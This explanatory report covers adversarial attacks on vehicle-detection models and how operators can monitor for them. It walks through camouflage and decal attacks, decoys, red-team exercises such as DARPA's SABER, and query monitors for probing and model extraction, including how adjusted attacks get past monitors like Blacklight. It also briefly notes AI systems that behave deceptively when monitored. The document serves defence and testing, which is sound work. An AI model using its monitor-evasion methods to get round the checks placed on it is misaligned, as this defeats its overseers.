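The most effective disguises tend to be the hardest to put on a real vehicle. Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues (2024), in *Texture- and Shape-Based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection*, measured this trade-off at Carnegie Mellon University and the US Army Research Laboratory. They calculated colour patterns and changes of shape for computer models of cars, placed the cars in overhead images, and counted how many the detectors lost:

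EASR = (|V_dm| − |V_md|) / |V_dd ∪ V_dm|

EASR stands for effective attack success rate. V_dm is the set of vehicles that the detector found before the change and missed afterwards, V_md is the set it missed before and found afterwards, and V_dd is the set it found both times. The numerator is the net loss in vehicles found, and the denominator is the number found before the change.

The researchers also gave each disguise a practicality score. It goes up or down by one point each for production cost, difficulty of installation, and interference with driving, counted separately for colour and for shape. They tested the disguises on simple computer renderings and on more realistic ones:

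| Change to the vehicle | Practicality | EASR, simple images | EASR, realistic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any pattern, whole vehicle | −3 | 95.8% | 70.0% |
| Any pattern, windows left clear | −1 | 75.8% | 44.4% |
| Five fixed colours in 15 cm blocks, windows left clear | +3 | 12.7% | 44.6% |
| Shape only | −3 | 89.8% | 78.9% |
| Five fixed colours plus a changed shape | −6 | 87% | 68–70% |

The most practical disguise, a set of coloured stickers, hid nearly 45% of the cars that the detectors had found in the realistic images. Random stickers in the same colours, which also covered the windows, hid 20%. The sticker result differs greatly between the two types of image, so the figure for a real road could be far from either. Yeghiazaryan and colleagues attacked detectors trained on artificial images. Those detectors reached an average precision of 50% to 63% on real photographs, while detectors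 trained on real photographs exceeded 80% and might resist the attack better.

In the invented roadside attack, the camera flagged 72 of the 80 vehicles before the repainting and 24 afterwards, an EASR of 48/72, or 67%. That is close to the EASR of the strongest and least practical colour pattern in the realistic images. With stickers, which had an EASR of 45%, the camera would lose about 32 targets instead of 48, and its overall detection rate would fall to 74% instead of 66%. An operator who plans for the loss of 48 is therefore being cautious.

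### From simulation to real vehicles

All the results so far come from images edited or rendered on a computer. Physical trials are fewer, and many use toys. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025), for instance, tested its camouflage on 1:24-scale model cars in its "real-world" test. Fang and colleagues projected their camouflage onto 3D-printed models and photographed them with a smartphone.

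In the RAND desert trial, Hartnett and colleagues filmed 22 video sequences of a real Jeep, mostly from 400 feet, and tested one general-purpose detector and three they had adapted to overhead images. They found the printed patches "entirely ineffective". They also warn that none of the detectors suited the desert especially well, that they judged some results by eye, and that they did not explore the possible settings systematically.

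*Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021) tested patches on and around real cars and called such attacks a realistic threat, although light, weather, season and distance affected how well they worked.

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) compares simulated patches with printed ones on three cars, filmed from 40 to 60 metres up. In simulation, strips laid on the ground around the car worked best, reducing the detector's confidence by 86%. In the physical trial, a patch on the roof generally did better. It cut confidence to 20–34% of normal on a street and 21–75% in a car park, while the strips cut it to 43% on the street and 75% in the car park. The strips depend on exact placement beside the car, whereas a roof patch moves with it. Woo and Lee credit an earlier publication for the physical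 results, so these may not be new measurements.

Lowering a detector's confidence hides a car only if the score falls below the operator's threshold. If a car normally scores 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5, cutting the score by two thirds, to 0.3, hides the car, but cutting it by a quarter, to about 0.68, does not.

In Woo and Lee's simulation, the detector's mean average precision was 56% on untouched images, 20% when a random patch covered part of the roof, and 6% when the patch was a calculated one. The random patch alone caused more than two thirds of the total drop, which matters more to a roadside operator than the best pattern does.

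Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, found the same thing with detectors. They calculated roof decals using only colours their printer could reproduce, then compared each with an ordinary decal of the same size. In simulation, the calculated decals hid 3% to 7% of vehicles from four object detectors, and the ordinary decals hid between half and nine tenths as many. The calculated decals did better against models that label every pixel, but the effect faded quickly with height. They hid 69% of vehicles from one such model at 19 to 30 metres and 4% at 50 to 63 metres. At a resolution of 5.6 centimetres per pixel, a two-metre decal is only about 36 pixels wide, so finer detail disappears.

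The physical test used 24 pairs of photographs of two die-cast model vehicles, with and without the decal. It detected no effect, but with so few pictures it could only show that the true rate is probably below 13.3%. The simulation had predicted 12.1%, so the test does not contradict that prediction.

A roadside camera has less protection from distance and changing angles than a drone or satellite, because it is close to the road and every truck passes it at nearly the same angle. Shrestha and colleagues fitted a separate printable pattern to each of 24 vehicle pictures, and these patterns hid all 24 vehicles. A single pattern designed for every vehicle and height hid 10. Tailoring a pattern to a picture already taken is not a real attack, but an adversary who knows where a fixed camera hangs can come closer to this kind of tailoring than one hiding from a drone.

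*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports the strongest physical effect, from camouflage film on a model car:

| Physical trial | What the researchers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hartnett and colleagues | Real Jeep, drone mostly at 400 feet | No useful effect |
| Woo and Lee | Three real cars, 40–60 metres | Confidence fell to 20–75% of normal |
| Shrestha and colleagues | Two die-cast vehicles, 24 pairs of photographs | No effect detected, rate probably below 13.3% |
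| Fang and colleagues | 3D-printed models under a projector | Confidence fell clearly |
| *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* | Model car at 1:18 scale | 66–73% success, lower than in simulation |

The two trials with real vehicles disagree, possibly because they were run at different distances (400 feet is about 120 metres). None of the trials involved an enemy, a working system or a driver with anything at stake. *AutoDetect* (2025), a paper on detecting poisoned models in military applications, notes that the field still lacks large datasets of physical patches in operational settings, and that making one would be slow and difficult.

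### Multiplying false targets

Decoys have a much longer record in war than calculated patterns. Berliner Zeitung's *Russische Truppen sollen KI-Drohnen mit Puppen in Uniform täuschen* (2026) reports that the Ukrainian steel company Metinvest had delivered 250 replica guns and radars to the armed forces by August 2023. In 2024 the head of Ukraine's air force said that Russian missiles had hit dummy Patriot air defence systems and dummy fighter aircraft.

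Russia has sent unarmed decoy drones alongside armed ones since 2024. According to Maurin, two of these decoys, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya, carry a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar waves back towards their source. The lens makes a small, cheap drone look enough like an armed Shahed on radar for defenders to treat it as a threat. Maurin cites press reports that decoys made up half of the swarms.

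Attackers use decoys to make the defender spend more than they do. A decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western surface-to-air missile costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million. Ukraine has responded with cheaper interceptors such as the $2,500 Sting, which may cost less than the decoy.

Maurin suggests that deception should now target the whole automated chain of sensors and classifiers as well as the enemy commander. A new decoy might work until the defenders have collected enough confirmed examples to train their system on it, and even a decoy that fails might take up analysts' time. Maurin has a commercial interest in the idea as the founder of Fog Defence, a company that develops decoys, but acknowledges that the effect on classifiers is "my proposal, not an observed result".

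In November 2026, news outlets reported a cheaper decoy. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* (2026) describes photographs of pickup trucks parked along roads in occupied Ukraine, carrying uniformed mannequins beside mock machine guns to imitate the mobile teams that shoot down drones. UA.News' *Occupiers are placing dummy machine-gunners on old cars to distract Ukrainian drones* (2026) adds that the vehicles no longer run, so each post costs little more than scrap and old clothes.

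The claim that the mannequins are meant to fool AI comes largely from Exilenova+, a Ukrainian Telegram channel that published a twelve-second video and guessed at their purpose. UNN reports that there is no reliable data on whether the tactic works. AI may also not be the whole explanation. UNIAN's *Росіяни розставляють на передовій манекени-приманки для fpv-дронів* described Russian mannequins at the front in October 2024, when they were probably meant to fool pilots steering drones by video. A Ukrainian official has said that a person approves every strike even when AI helps find the target, so a mannequin may still have to fool a human. A second picture taken an hour later might expose it, because the mannequin gun crew will not have moved.

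Decoys leave the clearest trace in the operator's records. Suppose an adversary sends 100 harmless trucks disguised as targets past the roadside camera, and the system flags 90 of them. The operator receives 368 flags instead of 278, and the share of false flags rises from 35% to 51%. Reviewers would notice this within a day. But if they have time for only 278 flags and pick them at random, they will confirm about 136 real targets instead of 180, even though the model works as well as before.

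### The list for the roadside camera

The operator can now write out the second half of the threat model, feature by feature. In this example the targets are trucks, and a plate reader lets the operator look up each truck's registered owner, model and colour. The costs and times, like the rest of the example, are invented. A real operator could get better figures from a vehicle paint shop.

| Feature | Cost of changing it | Time needed | Trace left |
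|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers or printed panels | Very low | Under an hour | Odd pattern in the photograph, often repeated on several trucks |
| Load cover or tarpaulin | Very low | Minutes | Hidden outline, but the same length and wheel positions |
| Hour of travel | Almost none | Same day | More trucks at night or in heavy rain, when pictures are poor |
| Paint colour | Low | One or two days | Colour differs from the registration record |
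| Company livery | Moderate | Several days | Registered owner is not the company on the side |
| Outline, such as false panels | High, and the truck becomes harder to drive | Weeks | Shape does not match the registered model |
| Wheelbase or number of axles | Very high, close to buying another truck | Months | None in the photograph, but a new vehicle in the records |
| Number of decoy trucks | Moderate, for vehicles and drivers | A day or two | More flags, and a larger share of them false |

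Livery deserves more attention than its middle position in the table suggests. A reviewer who happened to look at an unflagged photograph would probably notice a strange sticker, but would see nothing wrong with a truck painted in supermarket livery. Only the registration record would expose the truck, and even that would fail if the adversary had copied the number plate of a real one.

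## Preparing records, baselines and trial attacks

Nearly every trace in the roadside operator's list can be found only by comparison. A reviewer can spot a truck whose colour differs from its registration record only if the photograph still exists. An operator can notice a rise in night-time trucks only by knowing how many used to travel at night. An operator who starts collecting this material after suspecting an attack will have nothing from before the attack to compare it with.

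Operators still need these records even if they test a system thoroughly before launch. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns American military testers that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. This is partly because the models are sensitive to small changes in input and developers change the systems quickly, which makes it hard to generalise from any one test.

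### What to store

It is tempting to store only the flags. The roadside operator would then keep 278 photographs a day and delete 9,722, including the photographs of every target the system missed. The operator needs a record of every vehicle:

| Item stored | What it allows later |
|---|---|
| Original photograph | Running another model on past traffic, or finding out when a paint scheme first appeared |
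| Score, including low scores | Seeing a group of vehicles slide towards the threshold before they drop below it |
| Model version and threshold | Separating the effect of an update from a change on the road |
| Camera, time and weather | Comparing a wet night with other wet nights |
| Number plate and the registration record on that day | Finding trucks whose colour or model does not match |
| Reviewer's verdict and its time | Checking the model, and later the reviewers |

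Suppose a reviewer finds a striped truck in June that the camera scored low. An operator who stored the photographs can search them for the same stripes and learn that the first such truck passed in March, while one who kept only the flags would take the June truck to be the first.

At two megabytes a photograph, the archive would grow by 20 gigabytes a day, or about 7 terabytes a year, which is cheap to store. Privacy is the harder problem, because most of the photographs show people who have done nothing wrong. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) based on three workshops and 87 papers, lists the risk that monitoring infringes privacy and security among the barriers practitioners face. The operator could keep every score, delete most photographs after 90 days and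 keep a random 1% for longer. The archive also needs protection from theft, because a thief could use the photographs and their scores to train a substitute model.

Rao and colleagues also report that logs are often scattered across a system. In the roadside example, the camera vendor holds the photographs, the police hold the results of their stops, and the vehicle licensing agency holds the registrations. The operator can join these records only if all three organizations use the same identifier for each passing vehicle and have synchronized clocks.

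### The reference period

A baseline describes normal operation through measures such as the usual number of flags, the share that are false and the spread of scores, broken down by hour, season and weather. The operator calculates it from a reference period and can then use statistical tests to compare each new day with it.

The roadside example shows why the operator has to measure how much the daily total of flags normally varies. If traffic were the same every day, the total would typically move by only about 11, and the fall of 48 after the repainting would stand out at once. But real traffic varies, and if the total typically moves by 25 during the reference period, a fall that large would occur on about ten ordinary days a year.

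The safest baseline covers a full year. The detection rate in the London facial recognition trials varied by nine percentage points within three weeks, so a baseline recorded in a single summer will not describe performance in a foggy November. If the launch can't wait, the operator can run the finished model on older footage from the same cameras. If neither is possible, the operator should list the conditions that the baseline does not cover, so that staff do not mistake the effects of snow, for example, for an attack.

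The best time to record a baseline is before the system has any consequences, while the camera runs silently and nobody gets stopped or fined. Adversaries then have no reason to evade it and nothing to learn from it. A baseline recorded later may already contain an attack, which would then be treated as normal. Some drivers will start obeying the law once the fines begin, so a silent period is a better guide to harmless traffic than to the number of targets.

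Rao and colleagues list baselines and the size of deviation that should trigger a review as a gap in current practice, so an operator will have to choose these figures and be able to defend them.

### A test set the developers never see

The operator also needs a fixed set of inputs with known ground truth, and should run the deployed model on it regularly. If flags fall but the model does as well on this set as it did at its acceptance test, the cause probably lies on the road or in the camera. If its results on the set have fallen too, something has changed the model, such as a faulty update or retraining on poisoned data. (A poisoned model that fails only on vehicles carrying a particular mark could still pass.)

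Developers who can see the test set may tune the model to it, even unintentionally, and its results will then look better than its performance in deployment. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of military AI, therefore requires an independent test set that testers do not share with developers. The set must not overlap with the training or tuning data and must include some examples unlike the training data.

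The manual also suggests letting the independent set grow over time, which would make this year's result hard to compare with last year's. An operator can avoid this problem by freezing the original set and reporting results for later additions separately, in dated batches. A larger set also gives a more precise result. With 1,000 photographs of targets, the operator can measure a 90% detection rate to within about two percentage points, but with 200 the margin is about four.

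### An alarm budget

A monitor checks the recognition system and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. For each alarm, somebody has to pull the photographs, look up the plates and perhaps call the police. If that takes two hours and the operator can spare a half-time employee, staff can investigate about ten alarms a week, in addition to the 278 flags that reviewers already handle every day.

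That figure limits how often each monitor can raise a false alarm. A monitor that examines every vehicle makes 70,000 decisions a week, so a false alarm rate of only 0.1% would produce about 70 alarms. A monitor that checks daily totals, 40 of them each day, makes only 280 decisions a week, so a false alarm rate of 1% would produce about three. That leaves seven for the monitor that examines every vehicle, which can then wrongly flag only one vehicle in 10,000.

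The operator can set each monitor's threshold by running the monitor over the reference period and choosing the value that would have produced the agreed number of alarms. This treats every alarm in that period as false, which is another reason to record the reference data before anyone has a motive to evade the system.

Without a budget, staff who receive 70 alarms will investigate some and ignore the rest, and nobody will have decided which. An adversary can also deliberately fill the queue, as it can use decoy trucks to take up reviewers' time.

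### Ground truth and the person who decides

Police stops supply ground truth for flagged vehicles. For unflagged vehicles, it has to come from a source that does not depend on the model, such as random police checks or an audit sample, in which people examine a random selection of them. The operator has to arrange this with the police before launch, including who records the results and how quickly. Rao and colleagues cite research finding that ground truth in deployed systems is often late, costly or unavailable. If results took three weeks to come back, the operator would miss about 1,000 more targets because of the repainted trucks before the first report arrived.

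One participant in the NIST workshops complained that it was unclear what the plan was once a monitor had detected an anomaly. The operator should name one person to act on the evidence, with a deputy for nights and weekends, and write down what that person may do without asking anyone else. This might include ordering extra police checks, lowering the threshold or restoring an earlier model.

The Department of Defense manual requires test organisations to support reverting a fielded system to an earlier version or a safer mode. An operator can do this only if it has kept the old model with its threshold and test results. Restoring the old model fixes a bad update, but it will probably not help against new paint, which the old model was not trained on either.

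### Trial attacks

In a trial attack, the operator sends altered inputs into the live system without telling the staff who monitor it. Police forces already place known people in a crowd to find out how many the cameras recognise. A trial attack also shows whether anyone notices when the cameras fail.

One coordinator outside the monitoring team chooses a change from the threat model, such as a tarpaulin or a false livery, and writes down the plan in advance. The coordinator can then have altered trucks driven past the camera or insert altered photographs into the data stream. Real trucks test the paint, the light and the lens, but they are expensive, and an adversary may see them. Inserted photographs are cheap and can be added at any hour, but they bypass the camera, and staff may notice signs of editing that real paint would not leave.

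The police need a contact who can call off a stop. After the trial, the coordinator has to remove the trial vehicles from the baseline, the retraining data and any published statistics, because leaving them in would corrupt the operator's data.

For each trial, the coordinator records what changed, when the first altered vehicle passed, whether the recognition model flagged it, whether a monitor raised an alarm, and when staff reached which conclusion. Suppose an operator runs 20 trials with these results:

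| Stage | Trials |
|---|---|
| Altered vehicles got past the recognition model | 14 |
| A monitor raised an alarm | 11 |
| Staff opened the alarm | 10 |
| Staff correctly concluded that someone was evading the system | 8 |

Staff noticed 8 of the 14 successful evasions (57%). Of the other six, the monitors missed three, one raised an alarm that nobody opened, and staff reached the wrong conclusion about two. Each kind of failure needs a different fix. Testing only the recognition model would have revealed the 14 evasions but not how the monitors and staff responded to them. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) similarly argue that tests of generative AI concentrate on flaws in single models and overlook the people and systems around them.

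The average detection time can be too low because missed trials have no time to record. Suppose staff noticed eight of the 14 evasions, after 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 15 days. The average is five days, but it leaves out the six that nobody noticed. If those six are counted as taking longer than any of the others, the median of all 14 is 11.5 days. At 48 extra missed targets a day, the 6.5-day difference amounts to about 310 missed targets.

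The size of a trial also determines which monitors it can test. Three altered trucks may trigger a monitor that examines single vehicles, but they will not noticeably change a daily total that typically varies by 25. Testing a monitor that tracks daily totals would need dozens of altered trucks.

### How little a perfect score proves

Suppose staff notice 30 trial attacks out of 30. If they would miss a share m of such attacks in the long run, the chance of this perfect score is (1 − m)³⁰. With a true miss rate of 10%, that chance is 4.2%, so a perfect score would be unlikely but possible. The usual convention is to rule out only those miss rates that would produce the result less than 5% of the time. For n trials without a miss, the highest rate that remains possible is:

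upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If staff catch all 30 trial attacks, the operator can say with 95% confidence only that staff miss less than 9.5% of attacks. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same limit, unless there are very few trials.

| Trials | Upper limit if staff notice all | Upper limit if they miss one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 30 | 10% | 15% |
| 60 | 5% | 8% |
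| 100 | 3% | 5% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.6% |

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the attacks that the operator fears. Thirty photographs of trucks with the same sticker are closer to one trial than to thirty. An operator might instead run six trials of each of five disguises. If staff notice all 30, the limit is 10% for the mixture but 39% for any single disguise.

Physical trials are also slow. At one a fortnight, 30 trials take more than a year, and the developers may well have replaced the model by then. Operators can run most trials with inserted photographs and use a few trials with real trucks to check that the photographs are realistic.

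### What official rules require

The Department of Defense manual, which took effect on 9 December 2024, is unusually direct about adversaries. Its live fire testing, which examines how systems survive attack, must cover evasion, data poisoning and attempts to learn about a model by querying it. Test plans must include a way to monitor the system and must track changes in data and model versions, and testers must "enable timely detection of data drift". The manual fits recognition models well because it concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model trains on labelled examples. But its procedures don't specify how quickly testers must detect drift or how many evasion trials are enough.

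It is also unclear how strictly the department will apply the manual. In January 2026 the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, issued an AI strategy that favours speed. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) explains that the strategy lists test and evaluation among possible "blockers" and creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Pete Hegseth, the department's secretary, promising to blow up such barriers. The manual is departmental policy, so the board could presumably waive parts of it, although other testing duties are set by statute.

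Civilian operators in the United States get less help from NIST. Rao and colleagues describe the problems of monitoring, mainly for generative AI, but do not offer methods for solving them. The only barrier they list specifically under security is the difficulty of detecting AI systems that behave deceptively when monitored. That does not help an operator whose adversary uses paint to fool a camera.

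Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, explicitly including evasion, the use of inputs designed to make a model err. Article 72 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The Act does not cover military systems, and a camera that recognises vehicles would not automatically count as high-risk. The European Commission proposed in 2025 to postpone the duties for high-risk systems, so operators need to check which date applies to theirs.

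### SABER

DARPA's SABER programme tests recognition systems by having a red team, a group that plays the adversary, attack military vehicles that steer themselves using AI. Its call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), plans one nine-month exercise against ground vehicles and another against helicopter-type drones. Each exercise has four experiments of about a week each. In the first, the red team uses only existing tools, to provide a baseline for judging the later ones.

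The red team starts without passwords, model files or hidden access, and may attack the surroundings, the sensors, the data or the model. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Nathaniel Bastian, the programme's manager, said earlier work had focused too much on the model.

DARPA scores the red team with this formula:

ARTE = 1 / (θ_P·P + θ_T·T + θ_C·C)

ARTE stands for AI red team effectiveness. P is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, T and C are the time and cost of the attack on a scale from 0 to 1, and each θ is a weight. DARPA wants the score to be 40% above the baseline by the last experiment. Suppose the weights are equal and sum to 1, and the first attacks halve the vehicle's performance, with T at 0.4 and C at 0.3. The baseline score is then 2.5. The red team could reach the target of 3.5 by roughly halving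 T and C, without reducing the vehicle's performance any further.

The formula does not account for whether anyone noticed the attack, which is what an operator most needs to know. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the exercises will experiment with how stealthy attacks are. The programme does not cover improving the defenders' systems, though the red team will share feedback with the defenders.

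Contracts began in early 2026. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a $3.9 million award to the defence company BAE Systems. The software company Kitware (2026) announced a $4 million award in May for work that includes physical attacks and field tests. HigherGov (2026), a database of government contracts, lists one SABER contract that runs from February 2026 to January 2028. If the programme follows the same calendar, the ground vehicle exercise began around June 2026 and will end around February 2027, followed by the drone exercise.

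DARPA appears to have published no results as of early December 2026. Participants in the exercises need at least a Secret clearance, and contractors need DARPA's approval before they publish anything, so civilian operators may see few of the findings.

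## Spotting an adversary who is probing the system

Like SABER's red team, most real adversaries don't have the model's files, so they have to find a working evasion by trial and error. They submit test inputs to the deployed system to learn what it accepts and rejects, which security researchers call probing. Operators can use these inputs to detect the adversary before any evasion succeeds.

### Why trial and error leaves a trail

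Suppose an adversary wants an online classifier to mislabel a picture of a truck, and the service returns only a label. The adversary alters the picture slightly, submits it, reads the label and tries again. Most alterations don't change the label, so the adversary needs many attempts to find the direction of the decision boundary. The final picture must still look like the truck, which limits how much any attempt can differ from the original.

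Probing the system produces a long series of nearly identical pictures, which ordinary customers rarely send. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) found that consecutive queries in an attack were 20 to 380 times closer together than randomly chosen pairs of ordinary photographs.

### Comparing each query with earlier ones

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built a monitor that keeps a history of queries for each account. It handles each new picture in four steps:

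1. A neural network called an encoder turns the picture into a list of 256 numbers. Its training places a picture close to a rotated or brightened copy of itself and far from other pictures.
2. The monitor finds the 50 stored lists from the same account that are nearest to the new one.
3. It averages those 50 distances and flags the query if the average is below a threshold.
4. After a flag, the monitor clears the history, and the operator closes the account at once or after a random number of further queries.

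The average in step 3 is:

d(x) = (1/k) × Σ ‖E(x) − E(x_i)‖, summed over the k nearest stored queries

Here E(x) is the encoder's list for the new picture, and k is 50. If k were 3 and the threshold 1.0, an ordinary customer's new photograph might lie 4.1, 4.6 and 5.1 from its nearest neighbours. The average, 4.6, is above the threshold, so the photograph would pass. An adversary's photograph might lie 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 away, and the monitor would flag it because the average is 0.3.

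Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the monitor would flag 0.1% of the training pictures if someone submitted them all in random order. At that rate, a service with a million queries a day would get 1,000 false alarms, and they acknowledge that a lower rate may be necessary in practice.

In tests on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, one attack needed 14,720 queries on average and set off 288 alarms before it succeeded, while another needed 325,200 and set off 6,377. In both cases the monitor raised one alarm for every 51 queries, almost as soon as it had the 50 neighbours it needs. When the attacker disguised each query to look unlike the others, the most effective version succeeded 76% of the time and set off 97 alarms. A simpler monitor that compared raw pixels instead of using the encoder raised only 12.

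Every attack without disguises eventually succeeded. The monitor protects the model only by making the adversary open a new account after each alarm, and more efficient attacks need fewer accounts. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) ran six attacks against the same monitor, and each succeeded at least 98% of the time using 2 to 21 accounts. The attack that needed the fewest queries averaged 67.

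### Fingerprints in a shared store

Li and colleagues' monitor, Blacklight, compares each query with those from all accounts, so opening new accounts does not help an attacker avoid detection. It reduces each image to a short fingerprint to make the comparison fast.

One detection method begins by rounding the pixel values coarsely. Each value from 0 to 255 falls into a band 50 wide, so a row of 112, 118, 64, 201, 230 and 33 becomes 2, 2, 1, 4, 4 and 0. If an adversary nudges the row to 115, 114, 67, 203, 226 and 36, the rounded row stays the same.

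Blacklight then slides a 20-value window along the rounded picture, one value at a time. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, which gives 3,053 overlapping windows. A hash function converts each window into a random-looking number that is hard to convert back. The operator mixes a secret value into the calculation so that an outsider cannot predict the numbers. Blacklight keeps the first 50 in numerical order as the fingerprint.

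Blacklight compares each new picture's 50-number fingerprint with every stored fingerprint and flags the picture if it shares more than 25 numbers with any one of them. A single value that crosses into another band changes at most 20 of the 3,053 windows, so the fingerprint usually stays the same.

A million fingerprints take up about 2 gigabytes and contain no pictures. The operator can delete the stored fingerprints every day and choose a new secret value.

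Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks on four tasks: recognising digits, road signs, small photographs and larger photographs. It detected every attack, usually within seven queries, and flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary pictures. When it also rejected the flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 attempts. An adversary who stopped after each rejection and waited for the daily reset would need about three years to complete the fastest attack.

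### Attacks adjusted to the monitors

Feng and colleagues then adjusted the same six attacks to the monitors, which stayed fully active throughout. This table gives the success rate of the best attack on each task, before and after the adjustment:

| Monitor | Task | Best ordinary attack | Best adjusted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight | Three image tasks, including faces | 0% | 99–100% |
| PIHA, which uses a different fingerprint | The same three | 28–39% | 99–100% |
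| IIoT-SDA | Malware in industrial devices | 91% | 100% |

Some adjusted attacks did much worse, including one that succeeded against Blacklight on ImageNet only 38% of the time. But an adversary can choose the best attack, and the extra queries would cost only about $1 to $18 at the prices of commercial image services.

With a stricter threshold, Blacklight flagged 0.9% of about a million ordinary pictures instead of 0.2%, yet every adjusted attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Part of the weakness is that an adversary can learn about the monitor from its rejections, which is one argument for withholding feedback.

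### Newer monitors

Later monitors examine the whole series of queries. An adversary can keep any two queries from looking too similar, but still has to search around one picture and move step by step. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) links each query to the most similar earlier ones. An attack then forms a tree, with clusters of queries around each step, while ordinary queries link up at random. On four image datasets, the adjusted attacks succeeded 4.08% of the time against this monitor and 77.63% of the time against Blacklight. The monitor's false alarm rate was 0.04%. *Mind the Gap* (Park, McLaughlin and Alouani, 2025) also trains a detector on how attack queries change from one to the next.

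Pictures from a fixed camera share a background, so they resemble each other even when nobody is attacking. Blacklight, a detector that looks for similar queries, flagged all 100 series of camera stills in one test by Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) and 96 of 100 in another. Their paper, *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, describes a monitor that adds a second check. In an attack, each query depends on the answers to earlier ones, so the model's scores follow a trend. The monitor collects at least 15 similar queries and flags them only if a statistical test finds that their scores depend on earlier scores.

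To test the monitor, Lee and colleagues hid the first 50 queries of each attack among 5,000 ordinary pictures and 2,000 camera stills. Across five attacks on ImageNet, it had an average detection rate of 100% and a false alarm rate of 6%, compared with 91% and 42% for Blacklight with its usual settings. The paper defines the false alarm rate in two ways, as the share of harmless queries that are flagged and as the share of flagged queries that are harmless. A 6% rate would make the monitor unusable at almost any scale under the first definition, but excellent under the second.

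They also report that no adjusted attack succeeded within 50,000 queries. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they tested adjusted versions of only two attacks, and neither got past Blacklight on CIFAR-10. Feng and colleagues had beaten Blacklight on the same dataset with the same two attacks 82% and 98% of the time, usually in a few thousand queries. The adjusted attacks in the newer test were probably weaker than Feng's.

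### Attempts to copy the model

Some adversaries query a model in order to train a substitute on its answers.

PRADA, a monitor by Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, looks for this by examining how far apart a client's queries are. For each new query, it records the distance to the nearest earlier query that the model put in the same class. With ordinary use, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. An adversary who generates artificial queries often moves each one by a fixed amount, which produces spikes at certain distances. Once PRADA has more than 100 distances, it measures how well they fit a bell curve:

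W = (Σ a_i x_(i))² / Σ (x_i − x̄)²

The x_(i) are the distances sorted from smallest to largest, x̄ is their average, and the a_i are constants that come from a bell curve. W is close to 1 when the distances fit a bell curve well, and PRADA raises an alarm when W falls below a threshold.

With a threshold of 0.96, PRADA caught all three attacks on a digit recogniser without a false alarm. Two of them switched from natural to artificial pictures after 100 queries, and PRADA flagged them 20 and 30 queries later. On a road sign recogniser, the setting that avoided all false alarms missed one of four attacks. A stricter setting caught all four but set off many false alarms when a simulated car photographed the same sign repeatedly while approaching it, as a real car's camera would.

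An adversary can defeat PRADA by spreading queries over enough accounts, or by adding three to ten times as many dummy queries to restore the bell curve it looks for. *D-ADD* (2025) reports that PRADA is also insensitive to a newer method of copying a model by querying it with ordinary photographs from unrelated collections.

Recent work on language models therefore looks at traffic from many accounts together. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) compares blocks of traffic, possibly from several users, with a baseline of harmless traffic. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tested several detectors, including one of this type, on real chat logs. The detector of this type had a false alarm rate of 11.6%, against a target of 1%.

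Khilar's monitor looks for groups of accounts whose topics shift together. In 17 weeks of data not used in its design, it caught simple copying campaigns spread over 50 accounts in 86–100% of weeks, with a false alarm rate of about 2%. Monitors that examined one account at a time caught almost none in earlier weeks. Campaigns that evaded every detector improved the copy at most 42% as much as an easily detected campaign did.

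These 50 accounts made up 14–50% of the accounts under observation, far more than a large service would face. When the share was 2.5% or less, no detector both caught the campaigns and kept false alarms low. A campaign that grew slowly during the weeks used for the baseline also usually escaped detection. Harmless customers who tested the model from several accounts set off one version of the monitor as often as real copying did. An operator could still use such a monitor to choose which accounts to investigate, but not to close accounts automatically.

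### Where there are no queries to watch

Even a perfect query monitor cannot detect an adversary who practises on a stolen or public model instead. Chen and colleagues say their method cannot detect this. The method also helps little when the adversary will accept any mistake. Their classifier was 92% accurate, so an adversary would need about 13 pictures to get one wrong answer, and the method would have little to detect because the pictures would not resemble each other.

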